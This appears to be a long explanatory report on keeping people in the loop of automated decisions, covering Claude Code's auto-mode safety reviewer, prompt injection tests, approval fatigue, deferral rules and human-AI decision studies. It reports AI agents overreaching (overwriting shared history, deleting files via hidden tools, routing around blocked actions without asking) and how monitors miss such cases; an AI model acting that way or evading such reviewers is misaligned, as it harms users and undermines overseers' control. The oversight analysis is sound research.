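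| | False alarms, 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses, 52 real cases of overreach | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. To see why Anthropic accepted this, suppose one action in a thousand is harmful. Out of 100,000 actions, both stages together would block 83 of the 100 harmful ones and about 400 harmless ones. The first stage alone would block 93 harmful actions and about 8,500 harmless ones, and the agent would repeatedly have to work around blocks on ordinary tasks.

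The 17% is a rough estimate. It corresponds to about 9 misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test couldn't include harmful actions that nobody noticed. The reviewer may do better or worse on those.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The same mistake could occur if a manager told an invoice agent to "sort out this supplier's details" and it replaced the bank account number. Anthropic says auto mode isn't a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

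By August, Anthropic had given the reviewer more information and stricter rules. The reviewer now receives information about whether the destination is public or private before the agent publishes code, and about what work is at risk before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work. Anthropic also designed the reviewer never to approve sending secrets outside, even if the user asks. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

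Some of these changes followed a two-week trial by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The reviewer's miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set that Anthropic never received, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This is better evidence than Anthropic's own tests, though Anthropic commissioned the work and reported the results.

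In another commissioned test, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode. None of the attempts succeeded, but this is weak evidence of how well the reviewer works, because only 0.09% succeeded when the latest Claude models ran without it. The test provides stronger evidence about the model reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Attacks on the model GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer, a reduction of about 69%. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

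Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using a model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks could account for some of the gap.

A test from outside the company was much less favourable. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks in which an ordinary command runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites files. With auto mode on, 62.7% of these tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% for the same agent with no approver in a different harness. On a broader set of coding tasks, the figures were 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% with no approver.

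The researchers ran the reviewer on an OpenAI model and used a Chinese model as the agent, so the percentages don't describe the product as Anthropic ships it. They were also comparing auto mode with a system of their own. But the weakness they exposed comes from the reviewer's design. The command "make clean" usually deletes temporary files, but it runs whatever instructions a project file lists under "clean", and those could delete the source code. A reviewer that judges only the command and the conversation can't tell which files will be deleted.

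Their own system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated environment and gives the approving model a short report of what changed. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state. When Caper replaced Claude Code's built-in reviewer, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-tool tasks and from 14.8% to 10.0% on the broader set. The report also reduced false alarms. On matching tasks in which the tool was harmless, the same approving model blocked 61.8% without the report and 1.0% with it.

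Knowing the consequences therefore seems to help models as well as people. But the method suits actions that software can try out and then undo, which the invoice company can't do with a bank transfer.

### Whether a person is still in the loop

Auto mode became the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on several plans the following week. Many people who used to approve an agent's actions will do so only if they change a setting.

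When the model reviewer allows an action, nobody is in the loop, because the action runs if the user says nothing. The user is on the loop if she is watching and can interrupt in time. If she has left the agent to work overnight, as engineers at Anthropic's customer Nuro do with research agents, she is out of the loop for any action the agent can't undo by morning. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task without asking her. She is in the loop when the agent stops to ask her, and after 3 consecutive or 20 total blocks.

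The user still decides some things in advance. She can write rules that the harness applies before the model reviewer checks an action, and she can tell the reviewer which outside services to trust.

Asking a person to decide after a model has repeatedly blocked actions is a sensible precaution, but it may be a weak one. That person has less reason to be tired and more reason to be suspicious than someone who has approved everything all day. But in Yan's experiment, which is the closest evidence, a model identified all the overreach and people approved nearly half of it. Participants saw only a neutral description of each action. People might catch more if the request also explained why the model had blocked earlier attempts, but Yan did not test that.

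### The break-even catch rate

At $2 a review, the invoice company breaks even when its clerks catch 40% of the errors. The table applies catch rates from the experiments to the company's 20 daily errors. None of the studies tested invoice clerks, so the table shows how much the outcome depends on the catch rate but doesn't predict the company's results.

| Catch rate | Where the rate comes from | Daily saving | After $4,000 of reviews |
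|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | The original assumption | $8,000 | $4,000 gain |
| 59.6% | Yan, approving every action | $5,960 | $1,960 gain |
| 45% | Hossain and colleagues, short description | $4,500 | $500 gain |
| 40% | Break-even | $4,000 | $0 |
| 17% | Anthropic, early in a session | $1,700 | $2,300 loss |
| 13.6% | Anthropic, all testers | $1,360 | $2,640 loss |
| 5% | Anthropic, after 50 requests | $500 | $3,500 loss |

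A clerk who spends 3 minutes on each invoice reaches her fiftieth after two and a half hours. If her attention fell as the testers' seems to have, the company would lose money on her reviews for most of the day.

A clerk who clicks through requests also spends less time on them, which lowers the catch rate needed to break even. If each review took 10 seconds, it would cost about 11 cents, and even a 5% catch rate would save 25 cents a review. But the company would still lose $9,500 a day to bad payments that clerks had approved.

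The break-even rate also falls as the amount at stake rises. With a 13.6% catch rate and the same error rate, a $2 review pays for itself only when an error would cost more than about $1,470. On a $40,000 payment, the review would prevent $54 in losses on average. Even inattentive reviewers can be worth paying for on the largest payments, though the company would also have the most reason to improve their attention there.

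Suppose the company has a model review each invoice before the clerks do. The model costs 2 cents an invoice and has the error rates Anthropic reported in March, although those came from coding and might not apply to invoices. For $40 a day, it would hold back about 17 of the 20 bad invoices and 8 of the 1,980 sound ones. The roughly 1,975 invoices it let through would include only 3 or 4 bad ones. Checking those 1,975 by hand would lose money, because even a perfect clerk would save an average of 86 cents for each $2 review.

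The clerks' time would be better spent reviewing the 25 invoices the model held, about 17 of which would be bad. This review would cost $50. But if the clerks approved bad invoices as often as Yan's participants approved overreach, they would release 7 or 8 of the 17, and the company would lose about $3,800 that it would have saved by leaving them on hold.

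## Passing difficult cases to a person

Deferral means passing a case to a person because the system is likely to get it wrong. For example, a model might select which payments to hold for clerks to review. An approval gate usually stops a type of action, such as any payment to a new account, whereas deferral depends on the individual case. It therefore requires an estimate of how likely the system is to be wrong and some reason to think that a person will do better.

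### Chow's rule

The standard rule for deferral comes from research on machines that read printed characters and could mistake a smudged letter for another. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, Chow (1957) assigned a penalty to each possible decision and looked for the system with the lowest expected penalty. The machine could also reject a character, leaving it for someone or something else to read. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described the best rule for rejecting, now known as Chow's rule.

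Let *q* be the probability that the machine's likeliest answer is right, *E* the cost of a wrong answer and *R* the cost of a rejection. A right answer costs nothing. Answering has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *E*, so the machine should reject the case when

(1 − *q*) × *E* > *R*, or equivalently *q* < 1 − *R*/*E*

If passing a case to a person is a fifth as bad as making an error, the system should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability doesn't otherwise matter. The system should answer at both 88% and 96%, so it only has to estimate which side of 80% each case is on.

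For the invoice company, the cost of passing on a case isn't fixed, because clerks miss some of the errors they receive. The earlier break-even rule allows for this and gives a threshold of $2 ÷ ($500 × 0.8), or a 0.5% chance of error. The average invoice has a 1% chance of error, which is above the threshold, but the company can do better than reviewing everything if it can tell risky invoices from safe ones.

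Suppose a model flags 200 of the day's 2,000 invoices, including 14 of the 20 that contain errors. Clerks who review only the flagged invoices catch 11.2 errors on average. This saves $5,600 and costs $400, a net gain of $5,200 a day, compared with $4,000 for reviewing everything. The other 1,800 invoices have an error rate of 0.33% (6 errors), which is below the threshold, so reviewing them would cost $3,600 and save only $2,400. Because the rule minimises total cost rather than the number of errors, the company would accept 8.8 bad payments a day instead of 4.

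False alarms raise the threshold a little. If clerks wrongly hold 2% of sound invoices and each late payment costs the company $20, a review of a sound invoice costs an extra 40 cents on average, and the threshold rises to about 0.6%.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how many cases the system rejects at each threshold. If the company raises its threshold from 0.5% to 0.6% and this releases 100 more invoices a day, each of those invoices has a 0.5% to 0.6% chance of being wrong, so the company should expect about 0.55 more bad payments a day. It could add up such steps to estimate the errors among all the invoices it releases, without checking any of them. The estimate depends on accurate probabilities, and a model's scores may not be true probabilities.

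### When confidence scores are wrong

A risk score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is wrong. For example, a calibrated model gets about 1% of the invoices it scores at 1% risk wrong. Calibrated scores can still be useless for choosing which invoices to pass to a person. If a model gets 1% of all invoices wrong and gives every invoice a score of 1%, its scores are calibrated but don't show which invoices are riskier.

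Suppose the model estimates a 0.3% chance of error for some invoices when 0.9% of them are wrong. The company pays them without review and loses an average of $1.60 on each compared with reviewing them. If the model instead estimates 0.9% when 0.3% are wrong, clerks review the invoices at an average loss of 80 cents each. Overconfidence is the more expensive mistake in this example. It is also harder to notice, because nobody reviews the invoices it affects.

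If every score is distorted by the same factor, the company can easily correct for it. For example, if each score is a third of the true risk, it can lower the threshold on the score from 0.5% to 0.17%. A single threshold is not enough when the distortion differs between kinds of cases. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposed a separate threshold for each class and tested this on remote-sensing images. The invoice company could likewise set different thresholds for domestic and foreign suppliers if its model is overconfident about only one group.

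Setting those thresholds takes a lot of data when errors are rare. If the company checks 1,000 invoices with similar scores and finds 5 errors, its best estimate of the risk is 0.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 1.2%. The company can't tell from this sample whether the group is worth reviewing.

With large language models, it isn't obvious what to use as the score. One common method is to ask the model the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two small Qwen models, with 20 answers per question. The score was informative on two sets of mathematics problems, but on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, it was nearly useless. When all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%.

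Saketos and colleagues also simulated a deferral system that assumed the agreement score was accurate. It did reasonably well on the mathematics problems, but on the medical questions its avoidable cost was 20 to 65 times that of a system that learned from expert feedback how accurate each score was. Larger models may produce more accurate scores, but the difference between subjects is a good reason to test a score on the company's own cases before using it.

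A system that learns from that feedback finds out whether an answer was right only when an expert reviews the case. If experts confirm the answers of the company's system on a few invoices at some score, the system may treat that score as safe and stop passing those invoices on. If the score isn't safe, no further reviews will correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious estimate of the model's accuracy, which starts at zero and rises only as evidence accumulates, so the system defers more at first. A company can also audit a sample of the cases the system didn't pass on, which has the advantage of continuing after this early period.

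### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for rejecting a case. In ambiguity rejection, the model can't work out the right answer for that kind of case. In novelty rejection, the case is too different from the training data.

More data may not resolve an ambiguous case. A supplier's honest change of bank and a fraudster's false one can produce identical invoices, so a model that receives only the invoice can't tell them apart. A clerk can phone the supplier to check. Hendrickx and colleagues describe this problem as a missing feature, and it is probably the best reason to involve a person, who can add information as well as a second opinion.

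Confidence scores can miss novel cases because a model may be highly confident in its answers on cases unlike its training data, such as an invoice in an unfamiliar currency. The usual remedy is a separate filter that compares each case with the training data before the model processes it. Hendrickx and colleagues note that such a filter works with any model and makes the reason for a rejection clear. But it can't detect ambiguous cases that look ordinary, because it has no information about where the model makes mistakes. A company that wants to catch both novel and ambiguous cases would need the filter and a calibrated confidence score.

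Neither would necessarily stop a good forgery, because a fraudster who copies a real supplier's invoice is trying to make the case look familiar and clear. So the company should keep its fixed rule about new account numbers even if it also uses deferral.

### Learning where the person is better

Chow's rule passes cases to a person based only on how likely the model is to be wrong, as if the person were equally accurate on every case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives an example where this fails. A model that screens for melanoma is inaccurate on tumours without pigment, so it passes them to a doctor. But the doctor is even less accurate on those tumours, so the patients would have been better off with the model's uncertain answer.

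In "learning to defer", the system learns from the person's record as well as its own. The table compares two systems, using made-up accuracies for four equally common kinds of case. One system passes a case to the doctor whenever the model is less than 80% likely to be right. The other does so whenever the doctor is more likely to be right than the model.

| Kind of case | Model right | Doctor right | Passed on below 80% | Passed on if doctor is better |
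|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mole | 95% | 90% | No | No |
| Rare condition the doctor knows well | 85% | 97% | No | Yes |
| Melanoma without pigment | 65% | 55% | Yes | No |
| Poor photograph | 60% | 80% | Yes | Yes |

Both systems send the doctor half the cases. With the fixed threshold, 78.75% of final decisions are right. With the comparison, 84.25% are.

The same reasoning applies to invoices. Suppose 2% of invoices from one supplier are duplicates, and clerks catch 90% of those. A review saves $9 on average and costs $2. Suppose 6% of another supplier's invoices have the wrong tax treatment, which clerks catch only 5% of the time. Reviewing one of these invoices saves $1.50 on average, less than the $2 it costs, even though the model is wrong three times as often. The company would do better to train the clerks or send those invoices to a tax specialist.

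Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the goal as a single loss for the whole team. In words, the loss is the cost of the model's mistakes on the cases it keeps plus the cost of the person's mistakes on the cases it passes on. In symbols,

*L*(*h*, *r*) = E[ ℓ(*x*, *y*, *h*(*x*)) × 1{*r*(*x*) = 0} + ℓ_exp(*x*, *y*, *m*) × 1{*r*(*x*) = 1} ]

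Here *x* is the case, *y* the right answer, *h*(*x*) the model's answer and *m* the person's. The function *r* is 0 if the model keeps the case and 1 if it defers to the person. E is the average over cases, and 1{…} equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The two ℓ terms are the losses from a decision by the model and by the person, and the person's can include the time she spends.

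If each wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and nothing else counts, the best policy defers to the person whenever they are at least as likely to be right as the model's most likely answer. Chow's rule is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same for every case. It is therefore a reasonable choice for a company that has no records of who gets which cases wrong, or whose reviewers do about equally well on all cases.

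Software can't easily minimise this loss directly, because small changes to the model usually leave the number of mistakes unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag instead add "defer" to the list of possible answers and train one model to give each answer a probability *g*. For each training example, the loss is

−log *g*(*y*) − 1{*m* = *y*} × log *g*(defer)

The first term raises the probability of the right answer. The second raises the probability of deferring, but only on examples the person got right. When the person is usually right and the model can't tell the answers apart, "defer" gets the highest probability. Mozannar and Sontag proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this loss leads to the best policy.

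A simpler method is to train the model alone, estimate how accurate the model and the person are on each case, and pick whichever is better. In principle, this also leads to the best policy, but it can fail when the model is too simple to fit all the cases. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases, in which the expert is perfect on the larger group. A simple model trained alone is fitted to both groups and does badly on each. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can be fitted to just the smaller group, leaving the larger one to the expert.

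A model that has learned to leave a group of cases to an expert may do very poorly on them, so the company can't rely on it for those cases when the expert is ill.

Deferral also affects fairness. Madras and colleagues argue that if a doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased model should defer to the doctor less often for that group. They found that learning to defer could make a system more accurate and less biased, though they simulated the human decision-makers.

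The main practical obstacle is collecting the data, since the system needs a record of what the person decided and what the right answer was. Standard methods for several experts need every expert's answer to every training example. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that queries at most one expert per example, either a person or an expensive model, and selects queries likely to be informative. It matched the standard method's accuracy with less than 40% of the queries. Even this would be hard for the invoice company to apply to fraud, because its clerks rarely see any and the company may not learn the right answer until months later.

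### Busy, tired and changing experts

The person's time may be the tightest limit. In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) assume that each person or model can take only a fixed share of the cases. They prove that the best policy subtracts a penalty from each person's or model's expected accuracy on a case, then gives the case to whoever scores highest. Each penalty is the same for every case and is only as large as needed to keep that person or model within their share.

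Suppose the invoice company's clerks have time for only a few reviews, and the last one they can fit in would bring a net gain of $5. Reviewing any other invoice would have to bring at least as much. Because a review costs $2, the expected saving must be at least $7, which raises the threshold from 0.5% to 1.75%. The company would release many invoices unchecked even though they are worth reviewing, which is a sign that it should hire another clerk.

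A fixed penalty for deferring a case to an expert suits a steady flow of work. Saketos and colleagues raise the penalty as the queue grows, because each new case delays those after it. Their system defers even fairly reliable answers when the queue is short, but only the least reliable ones as it gets longer. In their simulations, when experts were slow, this usually performed much better than ignoring the queue. It made little difference when experts answered immediately.

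Under this policy, the system accepts more doubtful answers when people are busiest, which may also be when something unusual has gone wrong. That may be tolerable for exam questions, but the company should let an invoice wait if the payment can't be reversed. Saketos and colleagues also assume that experts are always right, so their results don't account for a rushed expert's mistakes.

Fatigue also raises the threshold for review. If a clerk's catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, the minimum chance of error that justifies a review doubles to 1%. At a catch rate of 5%, which Anthropic's testers showed after 50 requests, the minimum rises to 8%.

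Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, account for fatigue in the rule that decides which cases go to a person. They assume a person's accuracy improves during a short warm-up and then declines as she handles more cases. Their system saves her for the cases where she will help most, and the designer sets upper and lower limits on her share of the work. It beat earlier methods on four sets of images. But the experts were simulated with the same kind of fatigue curve that the system had trained on, so the result shows that the method works if people tire in roughly this way.

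In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) track changes in a person's accuracy from their recent record of right and wrong answers, without assuming the changes follow a particular curve. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases correctly cleared (specificity) fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. In a simulation with chest X-rays, their method raised a standard measure of accuracy (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) from 0.792 to 0.836. They exaggerated the daily decline in this simulation to make differences between methods easier to see.

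In a smaller test with real people's answers, Mou and colleagues replayed 200 image labels from each of three annotators whose accuracy changed during their sessions. The system was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points more accurate than standard deferral, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. In the simulated version of this test, most of the benefit came from learning each annotator's usual pattern over time. Withholding all feedback about recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points.

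If most of the gain comes from a predictable daily pattern, a company could get much of it by scheduling breaks or changing shifts. That would also avoid the risk, which Mou and colleagues acknowledge, that employers could use a running record of each person's mistakes to monitor staff. A system that stops sending cases to a tired person also can't detect when she has recovered unless it occasionally sends her one. Mou and colleagues say the method needs testing with real clinicians before any high-stakes use.

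### A score that sets the number of readers

The strongest evidence on deferral in practice comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether an AI score could be used to decide which scans needed two readers. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women, screened between April 2021 and December 2022, to standard double reading or AI-supported reading.

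The AI gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. A person therefore always decided whether to call a woman back for more tests. The radiologists saw the score and, on higher-risk scans, marks on suspicious areas.

Hernström and colleagues reported the screening results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, and Gommers and colleagues reported the interval cancers in *The Lancet* in 2026. Doctors diagnose interval cancers between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening, so they include cancers that screening missed.

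| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial showed, as it had set out to, that the rate was not more than 20% higher with AI, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

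Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared before the next screening. Some of the other 65 might have surfaced at the next screening or later, and finding those early could help. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the new method would lead to unnecessary treatment. Results from later screening rounds, and eventually data on breast cancer deaths, would help show how many cancers were of each kind.

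Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The same uncertainty applies to this difference, because finding cancers that would otherwise never have been detected raises sensitivity even if screening misses just as many others.

The trial compared two whole workflows, so it can't show how much of the gain came from allocating readers and how much from the score and marks that the radiologists saw. Much of the extra detection probably came from the marks, since removing a second reader from most scans would not find more cancers. The trial also used one AI system in one country's screening programme, so it doesn't show that hospitals elsewhere would do as well with different equipment and less experienced readers. Nor does it show that the AI could safely read low-risk scans without a radiologist.

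The design may be more useful to other pipelines than the numbers. MASAI used the score to decide how much human attention to give each case, with a minimum of one reader. The invoice company could similarly assign one reviewer to every payment above $10,000 and add another when the model's score is high.

### Asking a question partway through

An agent can also keep the case and ask the user for the one fact it lacks. Answering a clarifying question, like those Claude Code asks, takes the user less time than taking over the whole task.

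As a first test, Chow's rule says an agent should ask a person when the expected cost of guessing exceeds the cost of asking. Suppose an agent is 70% sure that an invoice belongs to the marketing budget. A wrong guess costs $4 to correct at the end of the month, so guessing has an expected cost of $1.20. If interrupting a clerk costs $2, the agent should choose marketing and record that it was unsure. If the agent were instead 70% sure which of two suppliers to pay, and a mistake cost $500, guessing would cost $150 on average and the agent should ask.

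The test assumes that the answer will be right. People usually know what they want, but they may know no more than the agent about whether an invoice is genuine. The problem is worse with the fraudster's $500 invoice, because the agent asked the sender to confirm the new account number, and a fraudster will confirm it. The question needs to go to someone who knows the answer and has no reason to lie, such as the real supplier's finance office.

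The wording of a question affects how much work the clerk has to do to answer it. If the agent asks "How should I proceed?", she has to work out what the problem is. The agent can instead give her the relevant fact and a safe default: "Invoice 1187 gives a new account number. Shall I hold it until someone phones the supplier?" If it has several independent questions, it can ask them together so that she doesn't have to return to the task for each one. The agent can also continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, provided that it stops before any commit point that does.

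### What a handover must carry

In a handover, a person takes over the rest of the case. Customer service chatbots hand over a case when they can't solve the problem, when they don't have the authority to grant a request, or when the customer asks for a person. The customer may then have to start again, or the person taking over may act on a wrong understanding of what has already happened.

Suppose a supplier contacts the invoice company's agent about a late payment of $3,000. The agent finds the invoice, discovers that the delivery note is missing, and promises an answer by Friday. It then passes the conversation to a clerk. She needs to know:

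- who the supplier is, how the agent confirmed this, and what the supplier wants
- what the agent has already done, including its promise about Friday
- why it passed on the case, which here is the missing delivery note
- where to find the original conversation, invoice and purchase order
- what she has to decide, and by when
- whether the agent has stopped acting on the case

The agent can write a summary, but it may leave out a promise or state a guess as fact. Software should therefore use its own log to list the agent's actions, as it should on an approval screen, and link to the original documents. The clerk can then check the parts that matter without reading everything.

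Stopping the agent also prevents double payment. If the clerk pays the invoice while the agent is still working on it, the agent may pay it again, and the supplier would receive $6,000. The software should assign the case to one of them at a time and require an explicit step to return it. When the clerk returns it, the agent needs her decision and any new promises, just as she needed the agent's.

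Poor context also reduces how many cases are worth passing on. If the clerk needs 6 minutes on top of her usual 3 to reconstruct what the agent did, the review costs $6 instead of $2, and the minimum chance of error that justifies it rises from 0.5% to 1.5%. A company that responds by passing on fewer cases will let through errors it could have caught cheaply with a better review screen.

### Remote help for robotaxis

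Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, also request help from people while operating. Waymo, a US robotaxi company, calls its help service "fleet response" and, in a 2024 post of that name, compared it to phoning a friend. For example, a car that can't identify which lane is open at a building site can send a question to a remote worker. The worker sees live video from the car and a model of its surroundings, and can answer the question or suggest a route.

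Waymo says that the car remains in control throughout and doesn't rely only on the worker's answer. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told the US Senate Commerce Committee in February 2026 that remote staff guide the cars but do not drive them, and that some of these staff work in the Philippines. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey later that month, Waymo said that about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars.

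With one worker for about 43 cars, nobody could watch each car continuously. The Tempe safety operator was supposed to watch one car and take over within seconds. A Waymo worker waits for a question, and the car can slow down or stop until the answer arrives. This avoids the boredom of monitoring and the need for a fast takeover. But the worker can't help with a danger the car hasn't recognised, and an emergency would usually be over before she had looked at the video.

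Control is also less clear-cut than the statements suggest, because the worker can influence what the car does without steering it. The car may reject an instruction that conflicts with what its sensors detect, such as a suggested path with a pedestrian in it. But it requests help when its own information isn't enough to decide, so it may have little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. The staffing figures don't show how often the cars request help or how often the answers are wrong.

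The ratio also depends on the cars not all needing help at once. If each question took 30 seconds, 70 people working without a break could answer 8,400 an hour, or 2.8 for each car. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But some cars asked a person to confirm first, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo said afterwards that it would give its cars more information about power cuts so they could cross dark signals more decisively.

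## People who decide every case with AI advice

A judge who receives a computer's risk score before she sets bail decides every case, whereas a Waymo worker handles only the cases that a car flags for help. The score is one of several things the judge considers. Banks and welfare offices use the same arrangement, in which a model recommends an answer and a person decides. This is level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and the person is in the loop.

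An approver reviews an action that the system is ready to run, while a person who receives advice has to make the decision herself and could do so without the model. In practice, this difference can disappear. If the screen already shows "reject" and the clerk only has to click "confirm", she is approving the model's decision.

Unlike someone who receives only deferred cases, a person who decides every case with AI advice also decides the cases that the model would have got right on its own, so she can make the results worse as well as better.

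### When a person improves the result

Suppose the invoice company gets 1,000 claims a month from suppliers who say it underpaid them, and each claim is either valid or not. A model recommends an answer and is right 90% of the time, while a clerk working alone is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the claims divide like this.

| | Clerk right | Clerk wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 720 | 180 |
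| Model wrong | 80 | 20 |

The clerk and the model disagree on 260 claims. If the clerk picks the right answer in half of those, she gets 850 decisions right. The advice has helped her, but the model alone would have got 900 right.

If she picks the right answer in 80% of the disagreements and nothing else changes, 928 decisions are right, which is more than she or the model would get right alone. To match the model's accuracy, she needs to be right in 69% of the disagreements (180 of 260), which she could achieve by always following the model.

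The improvement may still not be worth paying for. The clerk spends 3 minutes on each claim, which costs $2, or $2,000 a month. This adds 28 correct decisions to the 900 the model gets right alone, so the company saves money only if a wrong decision costs it more than about $71.

The more the clerk's errors overlap with the model's, the less she can add. If their errors are independent, at least one of them is right on 980 claims. If the clerk gets wrong every claim that the model gets wrong, plus another 100, choosing between their answers can produce at most 900 right decisions.

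The person's errors are more likely to differ from the model's when the person has information that the model lacks. The clerk might phone the warehouse and learn that a delivery arrived damaged. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in criminal courts, divides what judges bring to a case into useful information that nobody recorded as data, such as a defendant's remorse, and noise, such as the judge's own fatigue or the defendant's demeanour. Useful information can correct a wrong recommendation, but noise can lead a judge to reject a right one. A judge has to infer remorse largely from demeanour, so she may not know which of the two she is acting on.

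People's information advantage over AI can also shrink. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people with a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. They found that people's own knowledge probably explained part of the success, and expect that knowledge to matter less as models improve.

### What the experiments show on average

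*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The paper measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores.

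People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was the better of the two, and better than people alone by 0.46 when people were.

The type of task also made a statistically significant difference. When people chose from fixed options, as a judge or a claims clerk does, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. When people created something, such as a text or an image, they did better by 0.19, although that gain could be due to chance because it rests on only 34 results. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference.

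One of the experiments used an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. When identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, the person, the AI or both would have been right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. People using the AI came close to that limit on birds, but on reviews they did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. The results fit this explanation, but they didn't test it directly.

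In October 2026 the same researchers published a second synthesis, *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the first.

| | 2024 synthesis | 2026 synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Results | 370 | 1,955 |
| Against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% interval for that loss | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

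The −0.35 estimate comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because most studies didn't test the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the loss to 0.20. AI agents searched for and screened the papers and extracted the data. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI found no wrong figures in 30 more, but these checks are too small to rule out errors.

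The two syntheses differ on explanations. In the newer one, people improved more over working alone when the AI explained its answer, and also when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as ideas to test, since experiments that used explanations may have differed in other ways.

Both averages somewhat understate how well people and AI do together, because an experimenter picks the better of the two after seeing their scores, whereas a company has to choose in advance. When the two are close, the higher score also tends to be partly luck, which makes the combination look worse by comparison. These effects probably can't explain the whole loss, because it is largest where the AI was clearly ahead. Since the newer synthesis includes only peer-reviewed papers, many of its experiments must have used models that companies have since replaced.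 Where today's models are further ahead of people, having a person decide every case may reduce accuracy more than these averages suggest.

### Judges with a risk score

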